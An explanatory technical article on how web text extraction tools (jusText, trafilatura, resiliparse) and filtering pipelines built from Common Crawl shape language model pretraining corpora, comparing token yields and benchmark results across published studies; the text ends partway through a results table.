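# How web text extraction and cleaning pipelines shape what language models learn

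## From a crawled page to training text

A large language model gets most of its language and most of its facts from web pages during pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Before pretraining, software strips each page down to plain text, guesses its language, tests it against a set of rules, looks for copies of it elsewhere and, in many recent corpora, scores its quality. Each step removes text, and a strict pipeline discards about 98% of it.

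### Common Crawl and its files

Most public work on these pipelines starts from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers web data on a scale they could not collect themselves. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the archive exceeds 10 petabytes and grows by roughly one crawl a month. Its *Blog* reports that the November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes) before compression. The organisation cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

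Some large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that companies often treat their methods of preparing pretraining data as trade secrets. Detailed public evidence about cleaning therefore comes mostly from open corpora, and it is hard to know how closely the leading companies' pipelines resemble the ones used to build them.

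Some selection happens before cleaning starts. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not fetch, and it prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links. It also truncates files larger than 5 mebibytes, a limit that was 1 mebibyte until March 2025 (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

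Each crawl comes in two main file types. WARC files hold the raw HTML of every page, along with the technical exchange between crawler and server. WET files hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted. In August 2026 the compressed WARC files came to 84.8 tebibytes and the WET files to 5.8, so the WET files are much easier to start with, but their text is also much dirtier. Common Crawl's *Get Started* guide uses the English Wikipedia article on Saturn as its example. The WET text opens with about twenty lines of menu items such as "Main menu", "Random article", "Donate" and "Upload file" before any text about Saturn. Menus, cookie notices, footers and other text outside a page's main content are called boilerplate.

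The alternative is to go back to the WARC files and run an extraction tool, software that turns a page's HTML into plain text and is meant to leave out the boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) prints a New York Times guide to flea markets as WET text and as the output of two such tools, trafilatura and resiliparse. The WET version includes a browser warning, a search box, login links and several repetitions of "Advertisement". Both tools remove nearly all of that, but they also remove text a model could have used, including the headline. Resiliparse keeps a note that the article comes from the paper's print archive, with its date, May 10, 1990. Trafilatura drops the note and the date, so nothing in the remaining text shows that the telephone numbers and opening days are decades old.

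### The usual order of steps

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that many later ones resemble and explains the order of its steps. The pipeline generally runs tests that need little computation first, starting with a check of the web address alone. It removes a page if its domain is on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, or if its address contains enough suspect words, weighted by severity. These filters mainly target pornography, gambling and fraud.

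Extraction comes next because the remaining steps need text to work on. Language identification then automatically labels each document with its language. RefinedWeb used fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and dropped any page whose most likely language scored below 0.65. Such pages usually contained no natural text. RefinedWeb also removed pages in other languages because the corpus was meant to be English.

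The pipeline then applies rule-based filters, which are fixed tests on surface features, such as punctuation or repetition, used to keep or drop a line or a document. Some of these filters detect repetition within a document. Deduplication, the removal of documents or passages identical or nearly identical to others, would catch some of the same material later, but it takes much more computation than checking a document against itself.

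Many pipelines now end with a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents, and keep only the top-scoring share. Developers train the classifier on a reference set, a small collection of text that they treat as good. RefinedWeb omitted this step to avoid the risk of adding further biases to the model.

This order is conventional, but some teams change it. FineWeb, for example, ran some of its rules after deduplication. C4, an early and widely used corpus, started from WET files instead of using its own extraction tool. One of its rules kept only lines that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. This removed most menu items, which is part of an extraction tool's job, but it also removed every heading and list entry without one of these marks. Because each step works on the output of the one before, a rule tuned to one extraction tool's line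 breaks may behave differently on another's.

These are the corpora that researchers compare most often. Where possible, their sizes are in tokens, the words or parts of words that developers count to measure training text.

- **C4** is about 750 gigabytes of English text from the April 2019 crawl. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built it at Google to train the T5 models.
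- **RefinedWeb** is a five-trillion-token English web corpus behind the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which released 600 billion tokens of it.
- **Dolma** is the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus of about three trillion tokens, which mixes filtered Common Crawl text with other sources.
- **FineWeb** is Hugging Face's English corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.
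- **FineWeb-Edu** consists of the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.
- **FineWeb2** is Hugging Face's multilingual counterpart to FineWeb.
- **DCLM-Pool** holds 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text, which Li and colleagues extracted from all Common Crawl data before 2023 as common raw material for filtering experiments.
- **DCLM-Baseline** is the 3.8 trillion tokens that the same team selected from that pool.
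- **Nemotron-CC** is Nvidia's English corpus from Common Crawl, which Li and colleagues count among the later work that built on theirs.

### How much text disappears

Token yield is the number of tokens left after a pipeline, or part of it, has run. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured it on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool. They ran three filters separately on the sample, then a fuller set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb, then the whole DCLM-Baseline pipeline.

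| Filter | What it tests | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | fastText's English score must pass a threshold | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | not too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences within the document | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | at least two occurrences of very common English words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb-style rules together | the three tests above and others like them | 13% |
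| Full DCLM-Baseline pipeline | the same rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Of the three single filters, the English filter removes the most text. Much of the loss is therefore text removed for being in another language, regardless of its quality.

The filters also overlap. If the first three acted independently, about 6% of the tokens would pass all three (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). The RefinedWeb-style set includes those three and others, yet it keeps 13%. Many pages must therefore fail several filters at once. For example, a page in Russian will usually fail both the English filter and the stop-word filter. Because of this overlap, removing a single rule from a pipeline may bring back much less text than that rule's own removal rate suggests.

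Deduplication and the classifier then remove about five-sixths of what the rules left. On the full pool, the share that remains is even lower, at 1.6% (3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens). Part of the difference probably comes from duplicates, since a small random sample contains fewer copies of the same page.

Other pipelines show comparable losses, though their developers counted them in different ways. RefinedWeb kept 48% of documents after language identification, 23% after rule-based filtering and a little over a tenth after deduplication. FineWeb went from 36 trillion tokens after its first filters to 20 trillion after deduplication and 15 trillion at the end, and FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of those 15 trillion. Mohri and colleagues found that with enough computing power, models did best on the unfiltered sample, so such cuts may not be wise at every scale.

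### Testing a step by training models

Token counts cannot show whether the lost text would have helped a model. To find out, researchers run a data ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models on corpora that differ in one processing step and compare the models' scores. FineWeb tested nearly every step this way.

To test whether a new rule improved the corpus, Penedo and colleagues prepared two versions of the text, one with the rule and one without, and kept all earlier steps the same. They drew about 28 billion tokens at random from each version and trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each sample, using the same architecture, settings and number of training steps. They did this twice per version, with a different random sample and different random starting values each time, and averaged the two results. For some deduplication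 tests, and to check that the gains added up, they trained on 350 billion tokens instead. In total, they trained more than 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

A model this small scores no better than chance on many benchmarks. The team therefore looked for ones on which scores varied little between training runs on different samples of the same corpus, rose fairly steadily during training, and were above chance. The first three measures below are among the eight the team chose; the fourth comes from DataComp-LM.

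- **MMLU** consists of 14,042 four-way multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and tests knowledge and problem solving.
- **ARC** takes multiple-choice questions from school science exams for grades 3 to 9, in an easy and a challenge set.
- **HellaSwag** asks which of four continuations best fits a short passage, a test of common sense.
- **CORE** is an average over 22 tasks, ARC and HellaSwag among them but not MMLU. It rescales each accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 1: (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 62.5% on four-way questions becomes 0.5, which papers usually print as 50.

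The method is strong because the models differ only in their data and in chance variation. When FineWeb found that text extracted from WARC files produced better models than WET text, it could attribute the improvement to the extraction. Comparing two companies' finished models doesn't support that kind of conclusion, because the models also differ in size, training length and much else.

It is less certain whether the result holds for larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes and found that scores at 412 million parameters correlated well with scores at 6.9 billion (r = 0.84), and scores at 2.8 billion almost perfectly (r = 0.98). *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora and found that rankings at 150 million parameters predicted the better of two corpora at one billion in about 80% of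 pairs. One billion parameters is still far smaller than the models that companies sell. How well small models predicted the ranking also depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC's easy set gave reliable rankings with very little computing, while the social-reasoning test SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Magnusson and colleagues repeated their largest runs with three random seeds, and for some corpora the standard deviation between repeats reached 2 percentage points on most tasks. With that much noise and two runs per version, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. FineWeb reduces the problem by choosing stable benchmarks and averaging over eight of them. But a one-point gain on a single benchmark, from one or two runs, is weak evidence, and Li and colleagues concede that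 they could not explore run-to-run variation sufficiently.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Li and colleagues used two evaluation programs to score two models of about seven billion parameters, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on DCLM-Baseline. On MMLU, the models scored nearly the same when the program compared the probabilities of whole answers, but close to ten points apart when it used only the answer letters.

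An ablation doesn't measure how much text a cleaning step removes, because every version of the corpus supplies the same number of training tokens. That loss has to be weighed separately. FineWeb left out C4's punctuation rule, the most helpful single C4 rule in its HellaSwag test, because the rule removed around 30% of all tokens. For a developer who is about to run out of text, keeping more of it may matter more than gaining a point on a benchmark.

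Finally, these tests are in English, mostly multiple-choice, and run on models straight after pretraining. They measure little about other languages, writing style, or how a finished chatbot treats its users. A filter that deleted all poetry might well leave MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag scores unchanged. Finding out what such a filter removes requires a corpus audit, which inspects the finished corpus or the discarded text directly, often without training a model.

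## How rule-based extraction tools choose what to keep

An HTML file consists of nested elements that tell a browser how to build a page. Some tags indicate what a piece of text is for, such as `<p>` for a paragraph and `<h1>` for a main heading. But the all-purpose container, `<div>`, only groups its contents, and sites use it for menus, adverts and articles alike. Extraction would be much easier if every site used more specific tags such as `<article>`, `<nav>` and `<footer>`, but many do not.

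A human visitor finds the article by its position, width and type size. To measure these, a tool would have to load the page's style sheets and scripts and render it, which takes too much computing for billions of pages. The widely used tools work from the HTML alone instead. It is also unclear what counts as main content, since reader comments are secondary on a recipe page but are the main content of a forum.

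### The plain text dump

A tool can avoid the problem by keeping all the visible text. Resiliparse's text converter does this by default, skipping scripts and styling. Its guide, *HTML2Text*, includes a small sample page for which the converter outputs the menu items, then the article, then the copyright line.

Common Crawl's WET files are dumps of this kind, which explains the clutter in the flea-market example from Li and colleagues. A dump loses very little text, but later filters have to remove the boilerplate.

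### Counting words, tags and links

Menus are mostly short pieces of linked text, while articles are mostly long stretches of words with few tags. An early method called Body Text Extraction (BTE) uses only the tags. It treats a page as a sequence of words and tags, and picks the start and end points that maximise this sum:

*tags before the start + words between start and end + tags after the end*

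The result is always one continuous stretch, so BTE cannot cut an advert out of the middle of an article.

jusText instead classifies each block of text separately. It dates from 2011, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron-CC. justext, a rewrite of the tool in the Rust programming language, lists the default thresholds of jusText 3.0.2. With those defaults, the algorithm works as follows.

1. **Split the page.** jusText removes scripts and styling, then cuts the page at every tag that browsers normally display as a separate block. These include paragraphs, headings, list entries, table cells and `<div>`.
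2. **Reject blocks full of links.** Link density is the share of a block's characters that lie inside links. Above 0.2, the block is bad.
3. **Set short blocks aside.** A block of fewer than 70 characters is bad if it contains any link. Otherwise jusText labels it "short" and leaves it for the last step.
4. **Count stop words in the rest.** Stop-word density is the share of a block's words that are on jusText's stop-word list for the language. Below 0.30, the block is bad. At 0.32 or above, it is good if it has more than 200 characters. Everything else is "near-good".
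5. **Settle the doubtful blocks by their neighbours.** jusText finds the nearest good or bad block on each side, and the edge of the page counts as bad. A near-good block becomes good if either neighbour is good. A short block usually needs a good neighbour on both sides, although a near-good block next to it can make up for a bad one. Short headings get an extra chance if a good block begins within 200 characters.

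The fourth step works because sentences need function words. A long block without them is usually a list, a row of keywords or a table. The fifth works because boilerplate tends to sit next to other boilerplate, and content next to content. The documentation for turbohtml, another extraction tool, points out that jusText does not locate the article within the page. A cookie notice in fluent English can therefore pass the same tests as the article.

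boilerpipe, from about the same time, has no word lists. It uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests whose order and cut-offs a program learns from labelled examples. Its developers began with 67 features and a set of 621 news articles in which people had marked the main text. After they had simplified the tree, only two kinds of feature remained: word count and link density, measured for the block itself and for the blocks before and after it.

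The finished tree is short enough to state in full. A block is boilerplate if more than a third of its words are in links. If it passes that test, the next step depends on the block before it:

- **If no more than about 56% of the previous block's words are in links**, any block of more than 16 words is content. A shorter one is content if the next block has more than 15 words or the previous one more than 4.
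- **If the previous block has more links than that**, the block needs more than 40 words, or a next block of more than 17.

Endredy and Novak (2013) cite an F-measure of 92% for this pair of features. This score combines the share of the output that is content with the share of the content that the tool keeps. But the tool's developers designed it for news sites, and much of the web looks quite different.

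### Finding the article first

trafilatura, the tool behind RefinedWeb and FineWeb, tries to find the part of the page that holds the article before it examines individual blocks. The main routine of trafilatura first strips out unwanted elements. It then looks for a comments section and moves any comments to a separate place. By default it adds them back after the main text.

Trafilatura looks for the article using a list of path rules, patterns that locate part of a page by its tags and labels. It stops at the first rule that finds a container with usable text. Inside that container, it deletes sections that match a second list of patterns, including teasers for other articles. It then makes two passes to delete containers, lists and paragraphs that are mostly links. It also deletes tables that are mostly links. If very little text remains, it searches the whole page for stray paragraphs,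 quotations, code and tables.

Unless the user chooses fast mode, trafilatura also runs, as a fallback, an older tool called readability, which scores the page's containers and keeps the best one. trafilatura switches to readability's text if its own is empty or less than half as long. It may also switch if its own text has no paragraphs, or more tables than paragraphs.

If the result is still very short, or contains leftovers such as sidebars and buttons, trafilatura tries jusText with looser thresholds: lengths of 50 and 150 characters, stop-word densities of 0.1 and 0.2, and a link density of 0.25. As a last resort, it makes a crude extraction from the original page. These rules are from the current source code, but the two corpora used older versions.

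Resiliparse is much simpler. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules as simple tests on tags and text patterns, written in fast C++. The user has to turn on its main-content mode, as the DataComp-LM team did for DCLM-Pool. Resiliparse then removes navigation blocks, sidebars, footers, some adverts and any elements it recognises as invisible. On the sample page in its guide, this mode removes the menu and a footer nested three containers deep, and keeps the heading, the text and the description of an image.

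### One page, three tools

Take an invented recipe page as an illustration. The results below follow from the tools' published rules, not from a test run. The HTML contains these parts, in this order:

- a menu of four links, in a `<nav>` element;
- the title, "Red lentil soup", which opens an `<article>` element;
- an ingredients table of twelve rows and two columns, from "Red lentils, 200 g" to "Salt and pepper, to taste", with 240 characters in all;
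- a paragraph of 223 characters about why the cook likes the soup;
- a paragraph of 124 characters that gives the method in full sentences, and ends the article;
- two reader comments, one of 81 characters and one that just says "Delicious!", each between a linked user name and a "Reply" link;
- a cookie notice of 108 characters without links, which the browser shows at the top of the screen even though it comes last in the file.

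| Part of the page | jusText | trafilatura | resiliparse, main-content mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | drops it: nothing but links | drops it: outside the article | drops it: navigation element |
| Title | drops it: short, and too far from good text | keeps it | keeps it |
| Ingredients table | drops it: short cells next to the menu | keeps it, as rows | keeps it, with spaces between cells |
| First paragraph | keeps it: long, with many stop words | keeps it | keeps it |
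| Second paragraph | keeps it: near-good, with a good neighbour | keeps it | keeps it |
| Comments | drops them: links on both sides | keeps them, at the end | keeps or drops them, depending on a setting |
| Cookie notice | drops it: between a link and the page's end | drops it: outside the article | drops it only if a pattern matches its label |

jusText's output explains how to cook the soup but gives neither its name nor its ingredients. All 24 table cells are short. On one side, their nearest decided neighbour is the menu, which is bad, and on the other it is the first paragraph, which is good. That is not enough to save them. The title also fails, because the table puts more than 200 characters between it and the first paragraph.

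jusText would keep every cell of the table if the table stood between the two paragraphs. It would also keep the cookie notice if the notice came just before the first paragraph, because the notice's ordinary sentences make it near-good, and a near-good block needs only one good neighbour. On the original page, boilerpipe's tree would drop the whole table except for its last cell, "to taste", which it would keep because a long paragraph follows.

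trafilatura does well here because the site put the recipe in an `<article>` element. Its fallbacks don't change anything, since the text is long enough and has two paragraphs to one table. Resiliparse keeps the same core text, but the cookie notice depends on what the site's developer happened to call its container. Resiliparse also has a setting that treats comment sections as main content, so two corpora built with the same tool may differ in whether they contain comments.

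### Length and speed

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared WET text with the output of resiliparse and trafilatura on ten WARC files, which held about 900,000 pages.

| Method | Characters per page | Tokens per page | Megabytes processed per second on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| WET | 6,580 | 2,824 | not measured |
| resiliparse | 3,227 | 1,329 | 4.55 |
| trafilatura | 2,901 | 1,179 | 0.56 |

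Both tools removed at least half of the WET text. Resiliparse kept about a tenth more text than trafilatura. These figures are averages over the pages for which each method produced text. Because an extraction tool sometimes fails on a page, the three averages may cover slightly different sets of pages.

The larger difference was in speed, with resiliparse about eight times faster than trafilatura. This is probably partly because trafilatura, by default, runs each page through readability as well as its own rules. The programming language also affects speed. In tests on three pages of different sizes, the Rust version of jusText ran 10 to 18 times as fast as the Python original, and the two versions extracted identical text from 919 of 925 other pages.

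WCXB's *Web Content Extraction Benchmark*, last updated in April 2026, gives newer figures of 28 milliseconds per page for resiliparse and 97 for trafilatura. Resiliparse is only about three and a half times as fast there, though the benchmark used different pages from the earlier comparison.

Even the smaller gap, between resiliparse and trafilatura, matters for a large corpus. DCLM-Pool contains 200 billion documents. If the benchmark's times held on a single processor core, resiliparse would need about 177 core-years to process them all and trafilatura about 615. With 1,000 cores, resiliparse would take roughly two months and trafilatura seven and a half. A team that finds a mistake in its settings has to repeat the whole run. MinerU-HTML, which uses a small language model for extraction, took 1,570 milliseconds per page in the same benchmark. At that rate, 1,000 machines would need about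 ten years to do the job.

The DataComp-LM team chose resiliparse for its speed, after finding that models trained on the two tools' output scored about the same. The difference in speed would hardly matter for a corpus of a few million pages.

### What the designs tend to miss

WCXB tests whether extraction tools keep the right text, which average length does not show. It compares each tool's output with a reference text for each of 1,497 pages and reports precision, the share of extracted words that belong to the content, and recall, the share of the content's words that the tool extracted.

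Resiliparse has a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.86, while trafilatura has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.79, so Resiliparse keeps more of the content but also more boilerplate. jusText has a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.70, which means it misses nearly a third of the content. BoilerPy3, a Python version of boilerpipe, misses slightly more. The test pages cover seven page types and are not a random sample of the web, so the figures would differ on Common Crawl. But the two tools that depend most on block length have the lowest recall, as their designs would suggest.

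Headings, dates, captions and lines of dialogue rarely reach 70 characters, so whether jusText keeps them depends on the surrounding blocks. If a site puts each line of a poem in its own paragraph, every block may be short, and with no good block anywhere on the page, jusText returns nothing. If single line breaks separate the lines, each stanza forms one block, which jusText is much more likely to keep.

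Tests based on link density cannot distinguish a menu from a reading list or bibliography in which each entry is a link. jusText rejects such entries, and trafilatura can delete the whole list, even inside an article. Lists without links, such as ingredients or specifications, pass the link-density test but often fail jusText's stop-word test. Recipe steps written in clipped phrases ("Fry onions. Add stock, lentils, cumin.") often fail it too. The losses are more serious for tables and code, which jusText generally removes or damages.

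**Languages other than English.** jusText needs a stop-word list for the language of the page. With an English list, a page in Finnish contains almost no stop words, so jusText classifies every long block as bad. The Rust version includes 100 lists, but none for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Amharic or Hausa. Choosing the right list is also hard, because pipelines normally identify a page's language after extraction. The same 30% minimum for stop words is probably stricter for Finnish and Turkish than for English, because they use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words like "in" and "from".

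There are ways around this, each with a drawback. A user can supply an empty list and set the stop-word thresholds to zero, which leaves only length and links to separate an article from a long legal notice. When trafilatura falls back on jusText without knowing the language, it merges all the lists into one, so a word common in one language counts as a stop word in all of them. PyPI's *jusText 3.0.2*, the tool's page in the main archive of Python software, records that in 2011 jusText began counting characters instead of words where possible, because words are hard to count in languages such as Chinese and Thai. But a Chinese sentence takes far fewer characters than its English translation, so a Chinese passage needs much more content to reach a 70-character minimum.

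Resiliparse has no stop-word test of its own, but a pipeline can add one. NVIDIA's documentation for its data-preparation software, *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, lists a default required stop-word density of 0.32. Switching from jusText to resiliparse in that software may therefore preserve much of the preference for full sentences.

Product pages, forums and course catalogues often have no long paragraphs, so jusText has no good block that would justify keeping the short ones. trafilatura is more likely to resort to its fallbacks on these pages, so different algorithms may process two pages from the same site and format them differently. If the main text and the comments are both still too short at the end, trafilatura discards the page. Resiliparse does better on such pages as long as the site labels its menus and sidebars with names its patterns recognise. Some sites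 automatically generate labels that are meaningless strings of letters and digits, which these patterns can't match.

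## What the choice of extraction tool does to the corpus and the model

### Extraction tools against WET files

In 2024 two teams tested whether text from an extraction tool produces a better model than ready-made WET text. Penedo and colleagues compared WET text with text extracted from WARC files by trafilatura. They kept only English pages and did no deduplication, so the WET text got little further cleaning. The models trained on trafilatura's text did clearly better, though the paper shows the difference only as curves on a graph.

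*DataComp-LM* applied RefinedWeb's rules to WET text and to the output of resiliparse and trafilatura, then trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on each version. *Blu-WERP*, a later paper from BluBridge Research (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025), also tested jusText. It filtered the text only by web address and language before training models of about one billion parameters.

| Measure | WET | resiliparse | trafilatura | jusText |
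|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE (DataComp-LM) | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.5 | not tested |
| Average of nine benchmarks (Blu-WERP) | 40.57 | 44.02 | 44.29 | 44.74 |

Models trained on WET text scored 3.4 to 4.2 points below models trained on the tools' output, and the tools were within a point of each other. The two rows use different scales, and the gap also depends on the tasks. On a wider average of 53 tasks, DataComp-LM reports 12.2 for WET text, 12.5 for trafilatura and 13.4 for resiliparse.

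Part of the gap may come from the fixed training budget. The average page is more than twice as long in WET form, so the 28.8 billion tokens in the DataComp-LM team's test would cover about 10 million pages of WET text, compared with 22 million pages of resiliparse output. Much of the WET text is also menus and footers. These experiments cannot separate the effect of training on fewer pages from any harm caused by the boilerplate itself.

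WET text may also help explain why some older corpora do worse. The DataComp-LM team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on existing corpora. The models trained on C4 and Dolma, which both use WET text, scored 34.2 and 35.0 on CORE, while the model trained on RefinedWeb, which does not, scored 36.9. But these corpora also have different cleaning rules, and Dolma draws on different sources.

### Similar scores from different pages

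The main extraction tools all beat WET text by about the same amount, so after 2024 it was reasonable to think that the choice between them hardly mattered. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText to check whether tools with similar scores also produced similar corpora.

They ran all three tools over the same raw pages. They then filtered and deduplicated each tool's output separately using the DCLM-Baseline pipeline, ending with a quality classifier that kept the top-scoring 11% of documents. They trained a model on each of the three corpora, at two sizes. The scores below are on CORE_V2, a later version of CORE.

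| Tool | Tokens left, smaller pool | Score, 1.4 billion parameters | Tokens left, larger pool | Score, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 39 billion | 28.5 | 193 billion | 42.6 |
| trafilatura | 27 billion | 29.6 | 135 billion | 41.9 |
| jusText | 25 billion | 29.3 | 124 billion | 41.2 |

Resiliparse has the lowest score at the smaller size and the highest at the larger one, but chance could easily produce this reversal. When the team trained the smaller resiliparse and trafilatura models three times each, the averages were 28.3 and 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0, respectively. Trafilatura's lead shrank from 1.1 points in the table to 0.3. The team could not repeat the larger runs enough times to measure their variation, so a real difference of about a point could still exist at the larger size.

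The pages themselves were much less alike. Of the pages that survived under at least one tool, only 39% survived under more than one, although all three tools started from the same HTML and their outputs passed through the same filters.

Deduplication causes some of this difference. If two sites carry the same press release, the pipeline may keep the first site's copy in one corpus and the second site's copy in another, so the two corpora contain the same text from different pages. To see how often this happened, Li and colleagues pooled the three corpora and deduplicated them again, which removed about 7% of the tokens. A rough calculation, which treats tokens as pages, suggests that such pairs account for only a minority of the mismatch. Even if every removed document had belonged to such a pair, about half of the remaining pages would still come from only one tool.

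The tools also differ in which sites they capture well. Among web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, 26.7% had at least 60% of their pages supplied by one tool, and 7.6% had at least 80%. An equal split would have been a third per tool. Many sites use one page template throughout, so a tool that handles the template badly may lose most of the site. The choice of tool can therefore determine whether a site is well represented in the corpus or almost absent.

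### Why later filters accept different pages

Later filters work only on the extracted text, so a small change in that text can move a document across a threshold. Blu-WERP, for example, drops documents with fewer than 50 words and those in which more than 30% of the lines are duplicates.

A village library's page might have a 45-word notice in full sentences and another 15 words in its title, date and photo caption. An extraction tool that keeps those short lines outputs 60 words, enough to pass the length rule, but one that drops them outputs only 45, so the filter removes the whole page, including the notice.

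The opposite can happen on a forum. Suppose a tool leaves the word "Reply" under each of 15 posts. If the output has 40 lines, 14 of them (35%) repeat an earlier line, and a repetition filter discards the whole discussion. A stricter tool that removes the reply links would keep the page in the corpus.

The choice of tool also affects quality filtering. The classifier scores a document by its words, so leftover menus and notices can change the score of a good article. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline keeps a fixed share of the documents, so its cut-off depends on how all the pages score. If a different tool raises the scores of many other pages, a page may drop out even though its own text is unchanged.

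This also explains why a tool's accuracy on single pages is a poor guide to the finished corpus. Extraction errors add stray lines or remove good ones, and later steps often keep or drop whole documents because of those errors.

### Combining the tools

If each extraction tool keeps good pages that the others lose, a developer can run several and pool the pages that survive filtering. Li and colleagues call this a union. They extract every page with three tools, filter and deduplicate the three sets of text separately, and then combine them. If more than one version of a page survives, they keep only one. In one variant they choose it at random. In the other they prefer resiliparse, then trafilatura, then jusText, an order that favours longer text.

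With the same classifier cut-off for all three tools, the combined text from resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText held 41–47% more tokens than the text from resiliparse alone. The paper's headline gain of 71%, from 386 billion to 662 billion tokens, requires a looser cut-off for trafilatura and jusText that keeps the top 15% of documents. A second deduplication reduces that gain to 58%. With equal cut-offs, the published token counts imply a gain of 31–37% after the second deduplication.

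Models trained on the larger corpora did about as well as the model trained on resiliparse's output alone. At 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens, the resiliparse model scored 47.4 on CORE_V2, and models trained on the four versions of the union scored between 47.6 and 48.0. On MMLU, the union models did slightly worse, scoring between 50.8 and 52.3, compared with 52.9 for the resiliparse model. These are single runs, and MMLU scores are especially unstable at this scale. In a shorter test, models trained on two unions that differed only in the method for choosing between versions of the same page scored 33.6 and 43.5.

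A simpler way to get more text is to keep resiliparse and loosen the classifier cut-off. Taking the top 18% of documents gave 650 billion tokens, almost as many as the largest union, and training on them gave scores of 47.1 on CORE_V2 and 47.4 on MMLU. Unions of similar size scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on CORE_V2 and about 3.5 points higher on MMLU. At around 550 billion tokens, the two methods scored almost the same. The evidence that a union beats a looser filter is therefore suggestive at best, and it applies to developers who need a lot of extra text.

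The union is most useful when raw pages are scarce. To simulate a developer running out of web text, the team took random parts of its smaller pool and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on each part for five times as long as before. When a pipeline left less text, training repeated that text more often. The ranges below cover the four versions of the union.

| Share of the pool | Resiliparse alone: passes over the text | Score | Union: passes over the text | Score |
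|---|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 15.0 | 30.8 | 8.7–10.5 | 32.3–33.5 |
| a third | 11.2 | 33.1 | 6.3–7.9 | 33.3–33.8 |
| half | 7.2 | 32.7 | 4.2–5.3 | 34.0–34.6 |
| all | 3.6 | 33.9 | 2.1–2.6 | 33.7–34.4 |

Every union beat resiliparse alone in the three settings where data was scarce. The size of the gain is less certain, since it does not shrink steadily as the pool grows. Resiliparse alone scored higher with a third of the pool than with half of it, which must be partly luck. With the full pool, the advantage mostly disappeared.

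A union takes more computing because every page has to go through three extractions and three rounds of filtering. Li and colleagues don't claim that these three tools are the best set. A fourth tool might add a lot if it works very differently from these three, but little if its design is similar.

### Token yield and who measured it

Nvidia chose jusText over trafilatura for its Nemotron-CC dataset mainly because jusText yielded more tokens. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) compared the two tools on 13 Common Crawl snapshots and judged their output about equal in quality after reading samples. With the same filters, jusText left 1,380 billion tokens and trafilatura left 994 billion. The FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 104 billion of jusText's tokens as high-quality, compared with 80 billion of trafilatura's.

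The team was preparing for training runs of 15 trillion tokens, long enough to repeat a strictly filtered corpus several times. It cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text, so more distinct text was worth having even without better scores. Models of eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens each, scored similarly with either tool, reaching 55.4 on MMLU with trafilatura and 54.1 with jusText, and averaging 60.6 and 60.9 respectively on the other benchmarks.

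Su and colleagues got 39% more tokens from jusText than from trafilatura, but Li and colleagues' pipeline kept about 8% fewer. The two teams used different filters and classifiers, and counted tokens at different stages. Yield therefore depends on the pipeline as well as the tool, and a developer can't safely assume that a figure from one pipeline will hold in another.

An extraction tool can have a low retention rate after filtering and still yield many English tokens. Blu-WERP reports retention rates of 49.96% for jusText, 43.25% for trafilatura and 19.44% for resiliparse. This seems to reverse the order that Li and colleagues found, but the rates appear to be shares of each tool's own output. jusText's stop-word test removes most text in other languages before the count begins, while resiliparse leaves that text for the language filter to remove.

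*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), the BluBridge team's next paper, shows the sharpest trade-off between yield and score. The team ran resiliparse, trafilatura and its own tool, Apex, on 10,000 WARC files, then trained a separate 530-million-parameter model on English text from each tool.

| Tool | English tokens | Average of nine benchmarks | Hours of processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 54.6 billion | 40.89 | 6.63 |
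| Apex | 54.0 billion | 41.23 | 4.31 |
| trafilatura | 35.5 billion | 43.30 | 47.33 |

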